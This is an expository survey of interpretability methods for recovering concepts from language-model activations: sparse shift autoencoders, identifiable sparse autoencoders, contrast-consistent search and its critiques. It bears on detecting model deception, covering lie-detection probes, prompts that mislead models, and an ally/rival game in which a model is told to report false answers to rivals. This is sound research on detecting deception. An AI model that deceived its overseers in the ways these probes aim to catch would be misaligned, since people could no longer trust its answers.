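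The attention mechanism, which lets one position in the text draw on others, allows still more changes. It computes dot products between vectors called queries and keys, so a compensating change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries. Many models also rotate pairs of entries in these vectors to mark a token's position, which restricts the changes but still allows a separate scale for each pair. Yao and colleagues describe a practical consequence. One method saves memory by discarding keys with high cosine similarity to other keys, and it can discard different tokens under two sets of weights that define exactly the same model.

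| Where the researcher reads the activation | Changes that other weights can undo | Do cosines survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains left in place | Reordering entries and flipping signs | Yes |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains moved into other weights | Any rotation or reflection, and one overall scale | Yes |
| After the last normalisation and its gains | A separate scale for each entry | No |
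| Queries and keys without position rotations | Any invertible linear map | No |
| Queries and keys with position rotations | A separate scale and rotation for each pair of entries | No |

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts, whatever an equivalent model would look like, but they argue that such a fact is about that model's weights and the training run that produced them. To claim more, a researcher has to show that the angle stays about the same in models trained from different random starting points. This applies to the residual stream too, because two separately trained models can differ by more than a rotation even if they make the same predictions.

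## Which further assumptions make individual concepts recoverable?

Even if activations are a linear mixture of concepts, difference vectors determine the concept changes only up to an invertible linear map. For example, a method could recover the sum and difference of truth and compliance instead of the two concepts themselves. Separating them requires a further assumption. A popular one is sparsity, which means that each pair changes only some of the concepts and different pairs change different ones. The researcher does not need to know which concepts changed in which pair.

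### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues built the sparse shift autoencoder on this assumption. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, it learns from difference vectors instead of activations. An encoder *r* turns each difference vector δ into a short list of estimated concept changes, and a decoder *q* rebuilds δ from the list. Both are linear apart from a constant offset. Training solves

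$$\min_{r,q}\; \mathbb{E}\left\|\delta - q(r(\delta))\right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left\|r(\delta)\right\|_0 \le \beta$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of a vector. The constraint means that the encoder may use at most β concept changes for the average pair.

Proposition 1 describes what happens without the constraint. Under the previous section's assumptions about linear mixing and the varying concepts, every solution that rebuilds the difference vectors perfectly has the form

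$$r(\delta) = L^{-1}\Delta z, \qquad q = AL$$

where Δ*z* lists the true concept changes, the columns of *A* are the encoding directions of the varying concepts, and *L* can be any invertible matrix. The encoder can scramble the concepts in any linear way because the decoder can undo it. Column *k* of the decoder is a weighted sum of encoding directions, $\sum_j L_{jk}a_j$, so adding it to an activation could change every varying concept at once.

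Proposition 2 adds the constraint, with β equal to the true average number of changed concepts, and two conditions on how the changes vary. The matrix *L* can then only reorder and rescale, so each decoder column is a single concept's encoding direction, up to scale.

The constraint helps because mixing concepts usually creates extra non-zero entries. Suppose that there are three concepts, and that equal numbers of pairs change concepts 1 and 2, concepts 2 and 3, and concepts 1 and 3. Consider a false solution that replaces the first variable with the sum of the first two:

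| Concepts that change | Non-zero entries, true variables | Non-zero entries, with $z_1+z_2$ in place of $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2.33 |

The false solution exceeds the limit of 2 because concept 2 sometimes changes while concept 1 stays the same, and the sum then changes too. The general proof works the same way. Since *L* is invertible, we can match each recovered variable with a concept it contains. If the variable also contained another concept, it would be non-zero in some pairs where the matched concept did not change, and the total would be too high.

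The guarantee for the encoder covers only vectors in the span of the varying concepts' encoding directions. A new activation also contains concepts that never changed within a pair, such as topic, and Joshi and colleagues note that training does not determine how the encoder responds outside this span. The result therefore supports steering more directly than it supports probing.

### Which sets of changes are enough?

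The argument only works if every concept stays fixed in enough pairs. Let *V* be the set of all varying concepts, and let *S* stand for the set that changes in a particular kind of pair. The support condition is

$$\bigcup_{S\,:\,k\notin S} S = V\setminus\{k\} \qquad \text{for every } k \in V$$

In words, the pairs that leave concept *k* alone must between them change all the other concepts.

The three kinds of pair in the table, {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, satisfy the condition. Only {2,3} leaves concept 1 unchanged, and it changes both of the others. Similarly, {1,3} leaves only concept 2 unchanged, and {1,2} leaves only concept 3 unchanged. The researcher can therefore recover all three concepts even though no pair changes just one of them.

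The condition fails if some pairs change concepts 1 and 2 together and the rest change only concept 3. The pairs that leave concept 1 unchanged then never change concept 2, which the condition requires. Because concepts 1 and 2 always change together, replacing them with their sum and difference adds no non-zero entries. The autoencoder still recovers concept 3, because the pairs that leave it unchanged cover every other concept.

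Partial overlap has a less obvious result. Suppose that compliance sometimes changes alone, but truth changes only when compliance does. The autoencoder could then use the variables $k + ct$ and $t$, for any number *c*, where *k* is compliance and *t* is truth. Its decoder columns would be

$$a_k \quad\text{and}\quad a_t - c\,a_k$$

It measures changes in truth correctly, but its steering vector for truth also changes compliance. Ideal pairs for truth, by contrast, give the direction that encodes truth but not the readout that measures it.

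The other condition in Proposition 2 is that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. Joshi and colleagues note that changes with only a finite number of possible values violate it, which is a problem for yes-or-no concepts. Take the pairs {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} again, but let every change be exactly +1. There are then only three difference vectors:

$$a_1+a_2, \qquad a_2+a_3, \qquad a_1+a_3$$

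An autoencoder can use these three sums as its decoder columns. It then needs one non-zero entry per pair, while the true concepts need two, so the sparsest solution gets the concepts wrong. If two concepts changed by 0.3 and 1.1 in one pair and by 0.9 and 0.2 in another, this solution would no longer fit, because no single column could rebuild both difference vectors.

### How well the method works on language models

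Joshi and colleagues measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each learned variable with a different true concept to maximize the average absolute correlation. A perfect score is 1. On artificial data with 3, 4 and 10 concepts, of which up to 2, 3 and 7 respectively changed within a pair, the method scored at least 0.99. An autoencoder without the sparsity constraint scored between 0.77 and 0.87, as expected if it recovered only a linear mixture.

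The language experiments used last-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Four small datasets consisted of word pairs that differed in language, gender or both, such as "king" and "queen". Four others came from existing benchmarks for truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and gender in biographies. The baselines were a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on large amounts of text, three kinds trained from scratch, and a linear probe with access to the labels. The table shows the scores for Gemma:

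| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Masculine to feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Language, gender or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
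| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The method beat every ordinary sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets, but its advantage was large only on the dataset with two correlated language changes. In Pythia, its advantage on that dataset nearly disappeared (0.71 against 0.70). The method still scored highest on seven of the eight datasets in Pythia, but six of those leads were smaller than the standard deviation of its own scores, and it scored lowest on sycophancy. A probe trained with labels did better than the method on the four benchmarks in both models.

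These datasets are also an easy test of the theory. The word pairs vary at most two concepts, and each of these concepts changes alone in some pairs, so none of the datasets tests the case where concepts can be separated even though no pair isolates them. Only the artificial data has more than two varying concepts.

Proposition 2 assumes that the encoder has exactly one output for each varying concept. In the main language experiments, the encoder instead had one output for each entry of the activation, because the number of concepts in real text is unknown. In a separate test on five datasets, correlation scores were between 0.93 and 0.99 with the correct number of outputs and between 0.69 and 0.76 with more outputs. However, the decoder columns of the wider autoencoders matched the true difference vectors better on held-out pairs, so a higher correlation score did not always mean a better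 steering vector.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers could draw any two texts from a dataset instead of building pairs. This would take little effort, but two random texts differ in many ways. The number of varying concepts could exceed the dimension of the activation, and a concept with many degrees, such as formality, would almost never be exactly the same in both texts.

### Other assumptions that separate concepts

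An earlier method takes the same two steps, from a linear mixture to separate variables, without assuming linear mixing. In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022) consider an agent that moves balls in an image. Each action adds the same unknown amount to some of the balls' coordinates in every scene, so the encoder's output must also change by a fixed amount for each action. This rules out curved encodings such as the cube of a ball's position, where a step from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 1 and a step from 1 to 2 would raise it by 7. Under some technical conditions, the encoder's output must be a linear function of the positions plus a constant.

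If each action moves one coordinate, the encoder recovers every coordinate up to order and scale. If the actions move overlapping blocks of coordinates, it recovers the smallest blocks they share, but the learner has to know which actions affect the same block. Ahuja and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on images of balls. The method assumes that each action always moves the coordinates by the same amount. This is reasonable for an agent that presses buttons but harder to satisfy with text, because an editor cannot make every sentence more polite by the same amount.

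Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, also allow nonlinear mixing, but replace pairs with labelled classes of observations, each involving some of the concepts. In one of their examples, sharks and turtles both have the concept "ocean", but only turtles have "shell". Every concept must be involved in at least one class, and the classes that do not involve it must together involve all the other concepts. This is the support condition again, with classes in place of kinds of pair. If it holds along with some further technical conditions, and the concepts are independent once the class is known, the data determine the class-dependent concepts up to their order and an invertible function of each.

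Part of this result holds even when the condition fails for some concepts. Comparing two classes still separates the concepts found in only one of them from the concepts of the other. But if all dog breeds share the features "barks" and "furry", no comparison between breeds can separate the two. Zheng, Xie and Zhang ran their tests on artificial data and five image datasets, not on language models. With the image datasets, they changed one recovered variable at a time and judged from the resulting images what it controlled, such as sleeve length or heel height.

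Other methods need neither pairs nor classes. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) start from the problem that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different components. A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of component directions and a code for each activation, which gives the strengths of the few components in use. Nelson and colleagues call it identifiable if independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. They chose this definition because measuring whether a method recovers the true concepts would require already knowing those concepts.

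Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary is not enough to determine the codes. For example, if the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 1) could be twice the first plus the second, or the first plus the third, and both codes use two components. To rule this out, they require that, for any two inputs, all the components active on either one be nearly perpendicular to each other. Researchers can check this requirement on a trained autoencoder. If the combinations of components are also varied enough, any two autoencoders with low reconstruction error must have nearly the same dictionary and codes.

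Language models may not meet this requirement. Joshi and colleagues point out that concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are often correlated, so their directions may be far from perpendicular. Their own method requires only that the directions be linearly independent.

Nelson and colleagues changed the standard sparse autoencoder by allowing negative strengths, penalising overlap between components, and giving the encoder several steps to find the code. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the share of active components on which two runs agreed rose from 11% to nearly 100%. On activations from Pythia-160M, agreement was 40% for the standard version and 63% when negative strengths were allowed. Adding the penalty lowered it to 53%, and adding the multi-step encoder lowered it to 38%, although that version rebuilt the activations most accurately. Nelson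 and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation. More stable autoencoders were no better at detecting known concepts, with probe accuracies between 90.6% and 90.9% for all versions.

Concept component analysis, which Liu and colleagues built on their theorem about log-probabilities, applies its sparsity penalty to a smooth substitute for the probabilities rather than to the recovered variables. Those variables represent log-probabilities, and a log-probability of 0 means that a concept is certainly present, so pushing them towards 0 would make concepts more active. The theorem guarantees a linear mixture, and Liu and colleagues rely on sparsity to separate it, citing earlier work on when this succeeds. They acknowledge that with limited data, several sparse solutions may fit equally well and some may capture noise.

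They trained the method on 200 million tokens and compared its components with supervised estimates for 27 concepts, each estimated from pairs that differed only in that concept. In three Pythia models, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, the best version had average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. In 113 classification tasks with few labelled examples, the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets that differed from the training examples, for instance because the text was translated or had letters inserted, the method did better in nearly all settings.

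Token order can also help identify concepts. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, assume that each concept directly affects only a few others, at the same token or later ones. With linear mixing and enough variation over time, this sparsity assumption determines the concepts up to reordering and rescaling.

| Method | Data | Main assumptions | What the data determine |
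|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Pairs with unknown changes | Linear mixing, support condition, continuous changes | Encoding directions of the varying concepts, up to order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Observations before and after fixed changes | Invertible mixing, one variable per change | Each variable, up to order and scale |
| Zheng, Xie and Zhang | Labelled classes | Invertible mixing, support condition for classes | Each class-dependent concept, up to order and an invertible function |
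| Nelson and colleagues | Single activations | Nearly perpendicular components, varied combinations, low error | Nearly the same components in every run, which may not be concepts |
| Liu and colleagues | Single activations | Text nearly determines the concepts | A linear mixture of log-probabilities, which sparsity may separate |
| Song and colleagues | Sequences of activations | Linear mixing, sparse effects between concepts | Each concept, up to order and scale |

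### Which assumptions can be checked?

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers can rarely verify the assumptions behind such theorems. In a language model, they can at least test some of these assumptions for concepts that are easy to vary.

If linearity holds, changing truth moves the activation by the same vector whether or not the response complies. A researcher can test this by writing four versions of a response, one for each combination of truth and compliance, and comparing the two difference vectors for truth. A large gap is evidence that linearity fails or that the edits changed something else. A small gap supports linearity only for these two concepts and similar texts. Song and colleagues describe linearity as an approximation, since language models contain nonlinear functions. Low reconstruction error is not evidence for linearity,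 because a linear autoencoder with enough outputs can rebuild any set of vectors. The sparse shift autoencoders rebuilt the difference vectors almost perfectly on all datasets, and Joshi and colleagues treat this only as a check that training had worked.

The researcher can also check the support condition for a given list of concepts by recording which ones change in each pair. The same record would give the correct value of β. Without such a record, Joshi and colleagues trained the autoencoder from several random starting points and chose the settings for which the runs agreed most. Agreement is necessary, since two runs that find different components cannot both be right, but runs can also agree on a wrong answer. In the example where every change was exactly +1, the sparsest solution consists of the three sums and is unique up to order and scale, so all the runs that found it would agree.

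No test on the same pairs can show that the list of concepts is complete. Suppose the researcher checks {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} and finds that the support condition holds, but a fourth concept, perhaps how confident the text sounds, changes whenever concept 1 does. The pairs then actually change {1,2,4}, {2,3} and {1,3,4}. The only pairs that keep concept 1 fixed also keep concept 4 fixed, so the condition fails.

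The researcher may notice this if the two concepts change by independent amounts. The difference vectors then span four dimensions instead of three, although noise can make the extra dimension hard to see. But if concept 4 always changes by half as much as concept 1, the difference vectors span three dimensions, as expected. The autoencoder recovers $a_1 + \tfrac12 a_4$ as one component, and every check on these pairs succeeds. The researcher would need new pairs that vary confidence separately to detect the problem.

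Zheng, Li and colleagues respond to such doubts by asking what the data determine under weaker assumptions. They prove that, for any two groups of observed variables, the hidden variables that affect both groups can be separated from those that affect only one. Their result requires neither linearity nor labels but, like the theorem on sparse mixing, it does not help if every concept affects every entry of an activation.

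### Recovered components have no names

Even if all the assumptions hold, the result is a list of unlabeled components. The difference vectors don't show which component represents truth, or whether a positive value of that component means true or false.

The name has to come from labels or from a person who interprets the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each decoder column to the activations in turn and reading the text the model generates. In their experiment with biographies, they used labels, choosing the column that correlated most strongly with the recorded gender of the person described.

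Naming the components is easier than fitting a direction from scratch, because the researcher chooses from a finite list rather than from all possible directions. A few labelled examples may be enough if they distinguish the components. But if the true statements in those examples are also the popular ones, the components for truth and popularity match the labels equally well, and the researcher may pick the wrong one.

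There may also be no single component to pick. Joshi and colleagues note that a concept with one everyday name, such as truthfulness, could correspond to two separate concepts in the model. They consider this ambiguity impossible to resolve in real language data, where nobody knows how the model represents the concept.

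## Can the logic of yes and no answers single out what a model believes?

Identifying which recovered component represents truth usually requires labels, which are unavailable if nobody knows the right answers. Labels also contain people's mistakes, so a probe that fits them may track what people believe instead of what the model believes. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find truth without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. If a model represents truth, some function of its activations should give opposite values to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Burns and colleagues expected few other features to behave this way.

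### How contrast-consistent search works

Let $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ be the "Yes" and "No" texts for question *i*. After subtracting each group's mean activation to remove the effect of the final word, CCS fits a linear probe *p* by minimising the average over all questions of

$$\left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero if the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also makes this term zero. The second term, the confidence loss, rules out that probe by pushing one of the two outputs towards zero.

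To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes:

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac12\left[p(x_i^+) + \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]$$

The fit does not determine whether a value above 0.5 means yes or no, because a probe that gives high values to false statements is just as consistent. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the one with the higher accuracy on the test set. This step uses labels and prevents the reported accuracy from falling below 50%. They note that logic could in principle show which assignment is correct. For example, joining a true and a false statement with "and" gives a false statement, so the group containing such combinations should be the false one.

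Averaged over ten datasets and five models, accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for the models' direct answers (adjusted so that each answer was equally frequent), and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS can find information that the model's answers do not reflect. The result is weaker evidence about deception, because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the wrong answers in it.

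### Any yes-or-no feature fits equally well

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss does not favour truth over other features. For their first theorem, let *h* be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

Substituting this into the two terms of the loss gives

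$$\left[h(q_i) - \left(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\left\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\right\}^2 = 0$$

The second expression is zero because either $h(q_i)$ or $1 - h(q_i)$ is 0. The loss cannot be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its averaged prediction is

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac12\left[h(q_i) + h(q_i)\right] = h(q_i)$$

The probe therefore answers every question according to the number of letters, and no probe for truth can have a lower loss.

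The second theorem also covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any yes-or-no classifier, there is another probe that has the same loss as the original and gives the classifier's answers. To construct it, we replace *p* with 1 − *p* on both texts of every question where the original probe and the classifier disagree. For example, outputs of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" become 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum differs from 1 by 0.1 in both cases. The theorem uses a corrected confidence loss that treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0, since the original version slightly favours low outputs.

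Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that although the theorems show that such probes exist, a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Linearity is a weak restriction on small datasets, though. If activations have more dimensions than there are texts, a linear probe can typically reproduce any labelling of the questions it is fitted to, as long as both answers occur. Such a probe may fail on new questions, but Burns and colleagues found that CCS probes often worked on entirely different tasks. Something other than the loss must therefore favour useful directions. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, which depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model.

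### What does the method find when another feature stands out?

Inductive bias might still favour truth. Burns and colleagues point out that CCS often works with very few pairs, and that the first principal component of the difference vectors reaches 70.1% accuracy, almost matching CCS. Both results suggest that truth is prominent in the activations. But it may not be the most prominent feature in every dataset, so Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to the prompts. They tested CCS, principal component analysis and k-means, which sorts the difference vectors into two clusters. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and an instruction-tuned version of T5.

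The simplest experiment used prompts that asked for the sentiment of movie reviews, with "Banana" added to the end of half of them and "Shed" to the other half. Both texts in a pair ended in the same word. On Chinchilla, the sentiment accuracy of CCS, principal component analysis and k-means dropped to 50%. Principal component analysis and k-means separated Banana prompts from Shed prompts instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting points. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations still contained the sentiment. Principal component analysis and k-means still did well on Chinchilla when the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the instruction-trained T5 was less affected by the added words.

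A more realistic prompt described Alice as an expert on movie reviews and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The instruction-trained T5 showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probes may only detect whether the word at the end matches the word in her stated opinion. This explanation is simpler than saying the probes found a representation of what Alice believes, and it fits the results equally well.

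In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The prompt showed her identifying the topics of texts correctly, except that she mislabeled texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give, although CCS did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer. In the instruction-trained T5, all the methods remained accurate.

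Even without an added feature, the wording of the prompt affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt asked for a literal interpretation and careful research. The differences were less systematic in the T5 models. The logic of negation does not determine which prompt gives access to the model's own view.

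### How much work does the logic do?

Principal component analysis uses no rule about negation, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. The way CCS makes predictions partly explains this. As Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out, the averaged prediction exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x_i^+) > p(x_i^-)$. For a linear probe with weights θ, this means

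$$\theta \cdot \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) > 0$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations after normalisation. The answer therefore depends only on the difference vector, which is also what principal component analysis uses. Fry and colleagues found several other losses that reached similar or higher accuracy than CCS, although they used labels to choose the settings of some of these losses. They conclude that the contrast pairs, rather than the specific loss, are what makes CCS work.

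They also advise against reading CCS's outputs as probabilities. On one set of yes-no questions, CCS gave confident outputs for activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input, but was right only 52% of the time. For activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its outputs stayed close to 0.5, but it was right 98% of the time.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS worked well. The consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation, contributed less than the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues had added to prevent a trivial solution. Average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone, and between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone.

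Schouten and Bloem explain this by the variance of the activations. A direction along which activations hardly vary gives outputs near 0.5 for every text, so it passes the consistency test without representing anything of interest. The confidence loss favours directions along which activations vary a lot, and in good contrast pairs the intended concept often lies along such a direction. If another feature varies more than truth does, the confidence loss steers CCS towards that feature instead.

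Their alternative looks for directions along which the two members of a pair move in opposite ways, and ranks each direction by its eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. On COPA, a dataset about choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, and the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, compared with a median of 55% and a maximum of 68% for CCS. The two large eigenvalues were a useful sign that the pairs varied in more than one feature, but Schouten and Bloem had to read examples to recognise sentiment and use labels to recognise truth. Even a single large eigenvalue would not show which feature it belonged to.

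### Removing distracting features

It is puzzling that "Banana" can affect a difference vector at all. Both texts in a pair contain the word, so under linear mixing it would cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models also represent combinations of features. The change from "negative" to "positive" may then move the activation by a vector $a_B$ when "Banana" follows and by a different vector $a_S$ when "Shed" follows. If each word appears in half of the pairs, subtracting the group means removes the average of the two vectors and leaves

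$$\tfrac12(a_B - a_S) \;\text{ in the Banana pairs}, \qquad -\tfrac12(a_B - a_S) \;\text{ in the Shed pairs}$$

This remainder has opposite signs in the two groups, so a probe can use it to tell them apart.

Laurito and colleagues propose to remove the remainder in three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. Features that the texts share remain, while the difference between the true and the false text should largely cancel.
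2. Sort these averages into clusters. In the example, this would ideally separate the Banana pairs from the Shed pairs.
3. Subtract the means of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster, and divide by their standard deviations.

Subtracting the means now removes $a_B$ in one cluster and $a_S$ in the other. Truth remains as long as the two answers are correct equally often within each cluster. The table shows the accuracies for Mistral-7B, with reviews in the first two rows and factual claims in the last two.

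| Prompt | CCS | CCS with clusters | Principal component | Principal component with clusters | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Answers attributed to a careful professor | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Clustering helped considerably with the random words and helped CCS with Alice's opinion, but it did not reduce the gap between the plain prompt and the professor prompt. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had, and they could not reproduce the result about Alice's implied opinion in three other models. The size of the problem therefore varies between models.

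The repair fails if the clusters separate pairs by their right answer. The average of a pair still contains the review, so clusters could form around positive and negative reviews. All pairs in a cluster would then have the same right answer, and the normalisation would remove truth along with everything else. Laurito and colleagues assume that the averages contain no information about the right answer, which they say seems to hold in practice.

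Clustering cannot separate the model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. Clustering removes a difference only if it is roughly the same for all the pairs in a cluster. A simulated professor's beliefs about a hundred unrelated questions vary from question to question, just as the right answers do, so subtracting cluster means does not remove them.

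Stricter tests of logical consistency would not obviously single out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because doing so helps to predict what they write. Those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so they would pass the stricter tests too. Collin Burns had suggested that there may be only a few truth-like features, in which case a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few.

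### Tests on less artificial data

The added words and opinions might exaggerate the problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes datasets that already contain competing features. One contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether a statement was correct, the predictions of CCS, principal component analysis and nearly all the other methods matched political leaning better than correctness. The exception was a method that combines many principal components.

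The size of the effect depended on the feature. In mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed it by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whichever feature is most prominent in the model. Applying cluster normalisation to some of the data did not meaningfully change their conclusions.

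Unbalanced data cause a separate problem. If every claim in the fitting data is correct, subtracting the group means removes truth together with the word "Yes". As expected, CCS and principal component analysis did much worse when all the mathematical solutions were correct. But this argument doesn't explain why they did at least as well as on balanced data when all the solutions were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues note that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods when they have no labels to check the answers against.

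Later methods can be more accurate without resolving the ambiguity. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, which searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. It reached 91% on TruthfulQA, where CCS reached 63%, and 77% on mathematics problems, where CCS reached 67%. Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back into the prompt. In earlier work, this method had produced labels of similar accuracy. On the political statements, its labels too matched political leaning more than correctness.

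### From consistency to belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On LLaMA 30b, the probes had low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. In two of the three layers they describe in detail, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one, although only about half of each group was true.

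Normalisation should have prevented this, and Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better version might do so. Subtracting the means stops a linear probe from separating the two groups perfectly, but the reported probes had a hidden layer, and a nonlinear probe can use other differences between the groups.

Their main objection would remain even with perfect normalisation. For a statement *x* and any property *P* of it, such as being commonly believed, the laws of probability require

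$$\Pr\left(x \text{ and } P(x)\right) + \Pr\left(\text{not } x \text{ or not } P(x)\right) = 1$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as coherent as a probe for "true". Checking whether a probe also obeys the other laws of probability would rule out some properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it would not come close to isolating truth.

They also question whether a successful probe would measure belief. If a model considers a statement 60% likely, a CCS probe with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its loss by moving them to 0.99 and 0.01, so training erases the model's degree of confidence from the outputs. At best, the probe shows whether the model considers the statement more likely true than false.

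Accurate predictions are not enough to show that a probe has found what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle gives him stock tips that are always wrong. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing the tips, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest, drawing on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that an activation pattern represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it for its task, and it can be wrong. CCS tests none of these conditions directly, and accuracy on labelled questions is evidence only about the first. Their follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), uses decision theory and formal epistemology to propose conditions that an internal representation should meet before researchers call it belief-like.

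## Do labelled honest and dishonest examples single out truth?

Fitting a probe to truth labels does not guarantee that it follows truth, so the problems of contrast-consistent search do not come only from its lack of labels. A fitting procedure receives only the labels, and another property may have exactly the same ones. For instance, if a model answers honestly throughout the fitting data, the true answer is always also the answer that the model should give. Two concepts with the same labels on every fitting example are aliased, and the fit cannot distinguish them.

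### Allies and rivals

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied aliasing with a simple game. A system prompt (the text that sets up a conversation) gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for which bit changes from trial to trial.

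Each trial has four labels. The table shows them for a flag of 1 and a code in which L means 0 and K means 1.

| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter is the earlier (0) or later (1) of the two in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The bit the model reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

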